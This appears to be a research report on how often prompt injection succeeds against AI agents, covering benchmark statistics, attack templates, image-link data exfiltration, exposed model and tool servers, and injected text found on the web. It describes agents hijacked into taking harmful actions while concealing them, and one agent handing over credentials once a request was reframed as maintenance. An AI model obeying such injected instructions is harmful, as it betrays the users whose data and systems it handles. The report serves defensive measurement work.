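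The mix of traffic in a test can favour the defender. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* used 15,000 hostile and 15,000 harmless connections at each level of perturbation. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hostile connections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In that test, 13,500 of its 13,650 alarms would be correct. If only one connection in 1,000 were hostile, the same classifier would produce 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones per million connections. An operator who blocks traffic automatically would have to raise the classifier's alarm threshold to avoid cutting off so many customers, and attackers could then evade detection with smaller changes to their traffic.

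Simulating the model is even riskier. Pandey and Bhujang used earlier published results to build a simulation of their AI security analyst. It predicted that direct orders to ignore instructions would make the analyst label 92% of malicious entries harmless, but the real model labeled none of them harmless. Results also go out of date quickly, and even the most recent tests on agents that can run commands, Shah's, date from April 2026.

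An operator can learn more by attacking a copy of its own system. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, the application affected the attack's success rate more than the agent design, the model or the harmful fix did. The attack worked in 97% of trials on a social network that logged many kinds of user input. It worked in 82% on a hotel booking service that logged only web addresses, where the encoding garbled the attacker's text.

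## How often prompt injection succeeds in tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published two success rates for prompt injection against Claude Opus 5. A single attack from a fixed collection had a 0.4% chance of working, while an automated attacker that had practised on the test scenarios succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts. Both figures depend on the attacker and the method of counting at least as much as on the model.

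### From AgentDojo to a public competition

In these tests, researchers give an agent an ordinary task, place an injected instruction in something it will read along the way, and check whether the agent carries the instruction out. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, did this for agents that call tools. It did not cover agents that write code or operate a computer through its screen, and it is not regularly updated. Fixed tests quickly become outdated because developers improve their models while the attacks stay the same. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduces an automated attacker, the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests by July.

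Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected new attacks for *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* through a competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

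The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer use. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker writes part of a marketing email in the same inbox to try to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a second check graded the answer.

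Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. That is reasonable given how much the participants knew, but their experience varied and the averages include everyone's failures, so a consistently skilled attacker could succeed more often.

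In total, 8,648 attacks succeeded, including some against every model tested. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Other ways of counting the same results give much higher figures. At least one attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Participants submitted a quarter of their attempts for judging, and about 13% of those succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. The concealment rule also lowers the rates, because it excludes harmful actions that the agent mentioned. Mentioning the action does little to reduce the harm if, for example, the agent has restarted a telecom operator's billing server. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the final answer. For Opus 4.5 that share was about a quarter, which implies that the model took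 the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. Participants didn't run out of working attacks, and on average they didn't get much better at finding them. Successes against several models did rise faster for a while, possibly because someone had found a template that others could reuse. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small wording changes.

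A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between ability and attack success rate was weak and could have been due to chance. How the developer trains its models seems to matter more, since the three Claude models all had attack success rates between 0.5% and 1.3%.

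### A benchmark made from successful attacks

Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two others. Success rates rose because every attack in this set had already worked at least once. The rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% to 2.5%, and the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 8.5% to 45%, although neither model had changed.

The results also depended on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Most attacks in the set had originally beaten less resistant models, so the results probably overstate how well a highly resistant model would withstand attacks designed for it. An attack sometimes failed when repeated on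 the same model, so one run isn't enough to tell whether it works.

Gray Swan has since run more competitions and updated the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives results for a version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on many models, and ran the tests itself. Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than other models.

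Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time in one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Among other developers' models, attacks succeeded least often against Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in computer use, at 4.1% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. In the first competition, tool use had been the easiest of the three to attack.

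The large gap between Claude and other models is probably real. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special safeguards against injection, while other developers' models ran through public interfaces that may have included some. It is harder to tell how well the results apply to new attacks. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave participating developers the successful attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones for robustness research. Later models may therefore have been trained on attacks similar to those in the benchmark.

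Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts at release, and its predecessor Opus 4.8 scored 5.5%. In the September card, Opus 5 scored 4.8%. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, more than a third of the new total.

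The test conditions had changed too. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its classifiers for dangerous requests switched on. If the cybersecurity classifier blocks a request to one of the newer models, Opus 4.8 can answer instead. This fallback may also have raised Opus 5's score, and the published figures don't separate the two causes. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% is almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's on the same test. Comparing it with the old figure for Opus 5 would wrongly suggest that the rate had only halved.

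### Why repeated attempts don't add up as expected

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table compares this formula with the figures Anthropic reported for the September benchmark.

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 | Formula for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
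| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

For Fable 5.1, rounding explains the difference. Anthropic's raw counts show five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and with that value the formula gives the reported 1.0%. Rounding can't explain the other two rows. Even if the unrounded rate for Opus 5 were 0.35%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.4%, the formula would give 5.1%. For Fable 5, the lowest possible result is 7.9%.

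The formula overestimates the success rate because successes cluster in certain scenarios. Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 10% chance of working in ten of 100 scenarios and no chance in the other ninety. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 15 attempts will succeed in 14% of scenarios. But 15 attempts have a 79% chance of success in each of the ten vulnerable scenarios, so the overall rate is 7.9%. With 100 attempts the formula predicts 63%, but the true rate can't exceed 10% because the attack never works in the other ninety scenarios.

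The discrepancy grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts a fairly close 38.2% for ten attempts, but 99.2% for 100.

Clustering also carries a risk for the operator. An average of 1% might describe an agent that almost never fails, or one that fails reliably on a particular type of ticket, in which case an attacker who finds that type needs only a few attempts. The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success if the attacker learns from failed attempts, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacking model did.

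### An attacker that practises on the test

Anthropic uses Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, to test models against a more determined attacker. Shade improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer models without further training. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario.

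Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic tested each model with and without its prompt injection probes, detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the results below, the models could reason before answering, which Anthropic calls thinking.

| Model | First attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes on | Scenarios with a success, stronger attacker, probes on |
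|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

When Gray Swan improved the attacker, the success rate against Opus 5 on the same scenarios rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and an attacker trained with better methods could push it higher still.

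Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 56.87% is harder to interpret, because all the successful attacks were against a different model, Opus 4.8. The cybersecurity classifier sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, which implies that nearly nine in ten of the attacks that reached it worked. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. Similarly, in the first attacker's test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests, and no attack worked in the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

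Fallback alone doesn't explain the gap between 0.1% on the benchmark and 56.87% here. About half the coding runs on the benchmark also went to Opus 4.8, and across all settings only one of the 1,653 runs answered by a fallback model ended in a successful attack. So Opus 4.8 resisted nearly all of the fixed attacks but very few from an attacker that had practised on the scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

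No injection succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered, which is encouraging, but those requests were not a random sample. The classifier diverts requests that look like cyberattacks to a weaker fallback model, and an injection that asks a coding agent to do damage will often look like a cyberattack. Fable 5.1 may therefore have received the milder attacks. The fallback model is also part of the product people use, and an attacker could try to direct an injection to it by adding text that the classifier treats as dangerous. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact.

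With the probes on, Fable 5.1's rate fell by more than three quarters, to 12.80%, the lowest of any model. But the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36, so the probes would help a lot against an attacker who gets one or two attempts but very little against one who gets 200. Sonnet 5's rate fell by only a fifth, perhaps because the attacks that got past the model were subtle enough to get past the probes as well.

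Anthropic describes testing against the stronger attacker as a stress test with a "highly permissive threat model". Real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts may give them away. This fairly describes a stranger who files tickets with the telecom operator, but it fits less well for someone attacking a coding agent on general sale, who can buy the same product and practise on it in private.

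Thinking before answering had no consistent effect. Without it, the stronger attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 doubled to 40.30%, but its rate against Opus 5 fell slightly to 84.94%. Comparisons with earlier cards need care because Gray Swan found that a changed default setting had caused some runs labelled "without thinking" to use it.

### Screens and browsers

Shade's attacks succeeded much less often against agents that operate a computer through its screen. It made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and two of the 2,800 attempts (0.07%) worked against Fable 5.1, one of them on a fallback model. The rate was 2.50% for Fable 5 and 0.18% for Opus 5. All five successes against Opus 5 came in a single scenario, another sign of clustering. Probes did not change Fable 5.1's result, although two successes left little room for improvement.

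On the fixed benchmark, by contrast, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in computer use, so which kind of agent appears safest also depends on the attacker. The stronger version of Shade was built for coding, and the coding results are a good reason not to assume that the 0.07% rate in computer use would hold against an equally improved attacker.

For browsers, Anthropic built its own test of 110 environments, selected so that the agent was certain to encounter the attack. Attackers developed the injections against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried each one ten times on newer models running in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products. The test is therefore static for the newer models, since it reuses attacks known to work on an older one.

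Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, a rate of 2.64%. The successes were clustered in ten of the 110 environments, or 9.1%. If each environment's ten attempts had succeeded independently at the overall rate, 23.5% of environments would have had at least one success. Fallback to Opus 4.8 was again the main weakness. Opus 4.8 received 11% of the attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. About 17% of the attempts it handled succeeded, compared with less than 1% of those Fable 5.1 handled itself. The attackers had practised on Opus 4.7, which may be why their injections worked so well on its successor.

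No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when Anthropic turned on auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Fable 5 had one failure in 1,100 attempts in this mode. The probes always run in the real product, so the rates without safeguards come from a configuration that customers can't use.

This is the card's best result for a protected agent, but it does not rule out successful attacks in other environments. Because successes cluster by environment, the uncertainty is better estimated from the 110 environments than from the 1,100 attempts. With zero failures in 110 environments, up to 2.7% of similar environments could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. This estimate also assumes similar attacks, and these attackers had not practised against auto mode.

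The Decoder reported a 0% attack success rate against Opus 5 in an earlier browser test with 129 scenarios. In the September test, attacks worked against Opus 5 in seven of 110 environments without safeguards and in none with auto mode. The Decoder's suggestion that browser-based injection may have been solved therefore holds only if, at a minimum, the safeguards are on and the attacker is using methods developed for something else.

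### Newer models and outside tests

Anthropic has released several models since Fable 5.1, including Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In separate tests of misuse, where the harmful request came from the user rather than from injected text, Opus 5.5 refused less often than any other model tested.

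Cheaper models also matter because operators often use them for routine work such as sorting tickets. The September tests did not show a clear benefit from using a larger model. Sonnet 5, which had no fallback, was harder to attack than Opus 5 in the coding and browser tests when the safeguards were off. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced those models in November, so Fable 5.1's figures no longer describe the company's most capable public model.

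Independent tests are smaller and harder to compare. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reports ten trials in which the user asked only for a summary of a software repository. In some of them, the agent ran untrusted code. Ten trials can show that an attack is possible in the full product, but not how often it would work for someone else.

VentureBeat describes the company Promptfoo's independent test of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. These attacks were jailbreaks, so the figures don't measure how often prompt injection succeeds.

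## What internet exposure adds

The success rates in these tests are for attempts on one agent. The total harm also depends on how many people can make an attempt and how many agents they can reach at once. An internet connection increases both, and it can also give a hijacked agent a way to send out stolen data.

### Open interfaces and private agents

Anyone can connect to the telecom operator's public chat without an account. An attacker can hide behind a rented address and switch to another when the operator blocks it. A failed attempt therefore sets the attacker back very little, and they can use the chat's replies to improve the next one. Model servers that companies and hobbyists run themselves often reveal more. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, tested a sample of 384 servers running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight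 models. About 75% listed their models to anyone who asked, so an attacker would know which model to download and practise on.

Outsiders can reach the operations agent only through text that ends up in its tickets and logs, and an internet scan wouldn't find it. A scan would also miss a coding assistant on a laptop behind a firewall, but outsiders can reach it through the public web pages it reads. Attackers have less control over a private agent than over a public chat, but the private agent usually has more valuable data and broader permissions because its owner trusts its users.

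### One email, many agents

Suppose an injection in an email hijacks 0.1% of the agents that read it. If 1,000 independent agents read the email, it hijacks 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 of them on average. The chance that it hijacks at least one is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts on one target, but each recipient gets only one email, so nobody sees a run of failures that might reveal the attack. A defence that cuts the success rate to 0.01% would lower the chance of at least one success to just under 10%. The attacker could bring it back to 63% at very little cost by sending the email to 10,000 agents instead.

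A company with one such agent faces a 0.1% risk from this email, which it might reasonably accept. But a vendor with a million such customers would expect 1,000 hijacked agents if the email reached them all.

Many real agents run the same model with similar instructions, so they tend to fail on the same text. In the extreme case, an email with a 0.1% chance of hijacking each of 1,000 agents works on all of them or none. The average is still one hijacked agent, as it would be if the agents failed independently, but the chance of hijacking any falls to 0.1%. That lower chance doesn't help defenders much if the attacker can test emails on a private copy of the agent and send only one that works.

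Self-hosted models are standardised enough that one attack could work on many servers. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research team SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found that 48% of open Ollama servers had models compressed in the same format. A flaw in how such models process certain text could affect many servers at once. The network equipment maker Cisco found that about 89% of the open servers it identified accepted requests in OpenAI's format, so an attacker's software would need little or no change to work on most of them.

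### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes how an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by reading the private data and sending it out. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these three.

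The way to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook. An email tool is an obvious route, but displaying an image can be enough. The agent writes an image address that points to the attacker's server and includes the private data. When the software tries to load the image, its request delivers the data. A link does the same if the user clicks it.

According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all of the published leaks of this kind, usually by blocking the route by which data got out. This works when one vendor controls the whole product, but not when users combine tools from different makers. Even a single tool can provide all three abilities. One tool for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public comments, read private code, and publish changes where an attacker would see them.

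The telecom operator's operations agent has all three abilities in the trifecta, because it reads customer details in logs, reads tickets from strangers, and writes replies to those tickets. The public chat has no private data beyond its own instructions, so hijacking it would reveal little. The trifecta is a test only for data theft. A hijacked operations agent could cause other damage, such as restarting the billing server, without reading private data or contacting anyone outside.

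Willison also distrusts filters sold as catching 95% of attacks. If such a filter missed a random 5% of the attacker's emails, the attacker could offset the filter by sending 20 times as many.

### Counting open model servers

Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and by default it requires no login. Several attempts to count the servers opened this way, including Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), have produced very different results.

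| Source | Date | Method | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | Search of FOFA, an index of machines on the internet | 155,423 |
| Cisco | Published September 2025 | Search of Shodan, a similar index, for the usual port | 1,139 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Scan of all ports, excluding likely decoys | 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, published January 2026 | Repeated scans with Censys | 175,108 |

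Much of the difference between the last two rows comes from how long each measurement ran. In the 293-day study, 36% of the servers appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. A total over many months includes servers that have since gone offline, and it may count some machines several times because home internet connections often change IP address.

Decoy servers can double a count of exposed servers. Censys first found 21,100 servers, more than half of them in one Amazon network. Over 70% of the machines in that network offered 49 or more services, while none at Hetzner, the next largest host, offered more than 26. Ordinary users rarely run so many services on one machine, so Censys concluded that many of the machines were traps set by security researchers. Excluding machines with more than 45 services halved the total.

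More than a quarter of the servers that Censys found used a port other than Ollama's usual one, and Cisco did not search those other ports. Cisco's tool could also find only servers that Shodan had already indexed and recognised, so its low count probably reflects these limits more than the number of servers.

Far fewer servers would process a stranger's request. About 1,500 of the 10,600 in the Censys scan (14%) responded to at least one of two harmless questions. In Cisco's study, 214 of 1,139 (19%) responded, and the others had no model installed, although a stranger might be able to upload one. Hou and colleagues got responses to text-generation requests from 57% of their sample, which would imply about 89,000 working servers. The Censys figure better indicates how many were usable, because Censys removed likely decoys and required an answer from a model. It may be somewhat low if slow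 servers timed out.

Servers visible on the internet don't necessarily accept requests without a login. When Hou and colleagues sent such requests to servers running two other popular programs, only 0.5% of the sampled Open WebUI servers and 2.8% of the vLLM servers responded.

SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of the Ollama servers advertised tool calling, which it treats as the most serious risk. But a model can support tool calls without having any tools connected to it, and Ollama only returns the model's request for a tool, which other software has to carry out. The 48% therefore doesn't measure the share of servers through which a stranger could take actions.

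### Open tool servers

An open model server mainly gives a stranger free computing time, while an open tool server lets them do whatever its tools can do. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server lists its tools, describes their inputs, and runs them on request. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz, points out that one general-purpose program can therefore explore any such server. Some servers also store credentials for a database or mailbox and use them on behalf of anyone who calls, which makes these servers confused deputies even when no language model is involved.

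For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate servers from FOFA and Shodan and kept the 7,973 that correctly completed MCP's opening exchange. About 41% required no login, 29% used a fixed key, and 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets users grant a program limited access through an existing account. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, mistakenly put online without a login, where anyone could see more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

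Higher figures often come from a different definition of missing authentication. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth, but many of those had another kind of login. In the one scan that recorded whether tools required a credential, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use them without one. Wiz found that about 42% of exposed servers returned real data to an anonymous caller and about 10% gave access to a sensitive system. Wiz also notes that some servers are intentionally open and harmless.

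The most dangerous tools run commands on the server. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 tool servers on 8,758 addresses on 28 April. Judging by tool names, 687 servers offered some control over the machine and about 90 could run commands. Censys never ran the tools, so it doesn't know how many worked. At least one server with apparent company passwords was probably a decoy. The count had passed 21,000 by 6 May, but Censys had begun scanning only on 24 April, so some of the growth probably came from better coverage.

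Tool servers also come and go quickly. Padilla found that 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared three days later. Only 9 of the 41 servers with the most severe flaws had disappeared, so these tended to stay online longer than the others.

### Exposed personal agents

Counts vary just as much for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can use its owner's email, calendar and other accounts. It spread rapidly in January 2026. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted visible instances by searching for the title of the control page, and the count rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week. Most still required an access token. The search missed instances that some owners had reportedly put behind a protected tunnel.

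Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, so counting instances instead of addresses makes the total 40% higher. For late March, *ASTELD* (2026) repeats reports of more than 500,000 instances, at least 15,000 of which an attacker could take over through known flaws. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives a Censys count of 63,070 for 31 March. The Censys count is more reliable than the 500,000 figure because it covers only instances that responded to a probe on that day.

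None of these scans counts private agents that read public content. The totals exclude an OpenClaw instance whose owner follows all the advice about network settings, even though it still reads email from strangers.

### Visitors to decoy servers

Researchers run honeypots, decoy servers with no legitimate users, to find out whether attackers look for open servers. Between October 2025 and January 2026, GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on honeypots that imitated Ollama. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days. These sessions contained harmless questions, such as how many states the US has, apparently to identify which model was answering. GreyNoise believes the people behind them were looking for misconfigured servers that would pass requests on to commercial models at the owner's expense. Another group, probably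 security researchers according to GreyNoise, tried to make the honeypots connect to outside addresses.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses with four honeypots that ran for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. The typical address made two or three requests, but one made 63,690, more than a fifth of the total. Session and request counts therefore mostly measure how persistent a few programs are. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four honeypots, so an operator who sees few probes can't conclude that few people are scanning.

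Most of the interactions were automated attempts to find servers and list their models, and some came from harmless scanners. But Elzer and colleagues also saw attempts to inject prompts, exhaust resources and install cryptocurrency-mining software. The honeypots returned prepared answers instead of running a language model, so the study shows that people try these attacks on open servers but not how often the attacks would succeed.

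### Resale of stolen access

Strangers have a financial reason to look for even unimportant servers, because someone else pays for the computing. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a trade in stolen model access, which they call LLMjacking. Their company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 honeypot sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. In the chain they describe, bots scan the internet for AI services, other software checks which ones work and how good their answers are, and a marketplace sells access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%.

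The checks came an average of two to eight hours after public scanning activity, which leaves an operator little time to notice a mistake. Cohen and Fogel cite this timing as evidence that the marketplace follows public scan results or runs its own scans. But anyone can read public scan results, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the scanners and the marketplace work together. The range of addresses that Pillar Security links to the marketplace also includes one of the two busiest visitors in GreyNoise's record, so the two studies can't count as independent evidence of two large campaigns.

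Selling access to someone else's exposed AI server requires no prompt injection. The buyers may have no interest in the server's owner, but enough of their requests can have the same effect as a denial-of-service attack.

### Logins and private networks

Requiring a login is the most effective remedy for an open interface. Cohen and Fogel expect it to stop opportunistic attackers, who can move on to an easier server. A login also lets the operator apply quotas to each account and close accounts that misuse the service. Requiring one for a public chat would turn some visitors away, but an operator that leaves the chat open can still keep private data and powerful tools away from it.

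A server that requires a login may still be poorly protected. Padilla often found fixed keys that were predictable or even empty. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 tool servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, including some that could let an attacker take over a user's account. The sample was not random, because the researchers chose servers that let any program register itself automatically, and 96.6% had flaws in that feature.

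Private networking prevents strangers from reaching the interface. The operator puts the service behind a firewall and lets staff connect through an encrypted tunnel. This keeps the service out of public scans and protects it even if its login is faulty. Moving the service to an unusual port is a poor substitute, since Censys scans every port.

Neither measure stops indirect injection. A login identifies who is connecting to the agent, but not who wrote the text the agent reads. In the billing-server example, the engineer who starts the investigation has logged in properly, but the stranger's instruction still arrives with the ticket. An email assistant has the same problem, because an inbox has to accept messages from people who have no account on the owner's systems.

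### Outbound filtering

Outbound filtering removes one part of the lethal trifecta by limiting where a system can send data. A firewall or the agent's own software allows connections only to approved destinations, so an image hosted on an attacker's server would not load. GreyNoise recommends the same measure for model servers, where it would have blocked the attempts to make a server connect to an outside address.

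The filter's protection depends on which destinations it allows. If it allows a public code-hosting site, an attacker may be able to collect the data from a page there. The telecom operator would also have to let the operations agent answer tickets, and an attacker who filed a ticket can read the answer, including any customer data in it. To prevent this, the operator would need a person to approve replies, or an agent that can't read customer data while it handles strangers' tickets.

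An attacker can steal credentials from an open tool server even if the server has no outgoing connection to the internet. Many cloud machines can obtain temporary credentials from a special internal address. If a tool server on such a machine fetches any address a caller gives it, the caller can give it the internal address and read the credentials in the tool's normal reply. Wiz obtained credentials this way from a few servers. One of the agents it tested refused a direct request for credentials but returned them when Wiz described the same action as routine maintenance. Blocking the internal address would stop this, and giving the server an account with no valuable rights would leave nothing worth stealing.

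## Injections found on the web and in real incidents

Thousands of public web pages contain text written to influence AI models, and a login doesn't protect an agent that reads them. These pages show only that someone made an attempt. Researchers who hijack commercial products show that an attempt can succeed, usually without harming anyone. Publicly confirmed harm to a victim is much rarer, and news reports sometimes claim harm based only on an attempt or a demonstration.

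### Searching the web for injected text

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Of the 27,860 matches, more than half were harmless text, such as tutorials and news articles about the attack. The other 12,075 were injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts (roughly, websites). That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

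Targeted searches of Censys and Shodan added 3,312 injections, for a total of 15,387 on 2,042 hosts. Far fewer people probably wrote them, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. One template, an instruction to repeat a fixed text endlessly, appears on 1,018 hosts, almost always on only one page per host. About half the hosts may therefore trace back to one operator or one piece of shared software.

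Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. People posting on someone else's site, for example in job advertisements or comments, wrote the rest. An agent that visits only well-run sites would therefore have encountered few of these injections. But Common Crawl misses most pages behind a login, including most social media, where posts by outsiders are concentrated.

Ordinary visitors couldn't see 87% of the injections. About half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. The others that visitors couldn't see were in comments, metadata, or text hidden by its colour or size.

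### What the authors want

Much of this text is aimed at software that copies websites. Khodayari and colleagues found 8,469 injections with instructions to produce garbage, 4,093 with objections to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. An injection could belong to several categories. The researchers class garbage instructions as offensive, but at least 1,593 of the 2,042 hosts had both garbage instructions and objections to reuse, so many site owners probably see the garbage instructions as self-defence.

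Another 1,521 injections promoted a product, person or website, including 48 that recommended a job candidate. Attempts to do serious damage were rare. There were 157 injected commands, some of which would delete files or databases, and 13 attempts to obtain secrets or a system's instructions, fewer than one in a thousand.

Google reported similar findings in April 2026. It also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to classify the matches and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, self-promotion, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading, which is a simple denial-of-service attack. Google found a few attempts to steal data, and no significant use of the more advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025. It did not say how many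 injections it found or what share was malicious.

Security companies describe more dangerous injections, partly because they select for them. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, presents a dozen examples from the company's own data, such as a page with instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. The most common aims in that data were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 gives no sample size for these shares, which almost exactly match six, three and two cases out of 21, although a much larger sample could also produce them.

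*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani, describes ten pages that the security company Forcepoint found in April 2026 by searching for four phrases. Sewani assigns each page a malicious aim, but several look like jokes. One contains an instruction to write a poem about corn, another contains an instruction to put the word "cows" in every summary, and the code of a third labels its injection "AI funnies". The page that Sewani classes as an attempt to steal access keys also contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest.

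The "AI funnies" page apparently uses the refusal string from Anthropic's documentation, so someone put that denial-of-service trick on a live website, whether or not they meant harm.

Sewani takes the shared wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling, but site owners copying from one another would explain it equally well. Adding up the companies' findings would count some pages twice, since the $5,000 page, for example, appears in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's.

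### Evidence of a trend

Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is hard to interpret without the counts, because a rise from 25 to 33 could easily be chance. Even a rise from 2,500 to 3,300, which is unlikely to be chance, might come from one site owner adding the same text to hundreds of pages.

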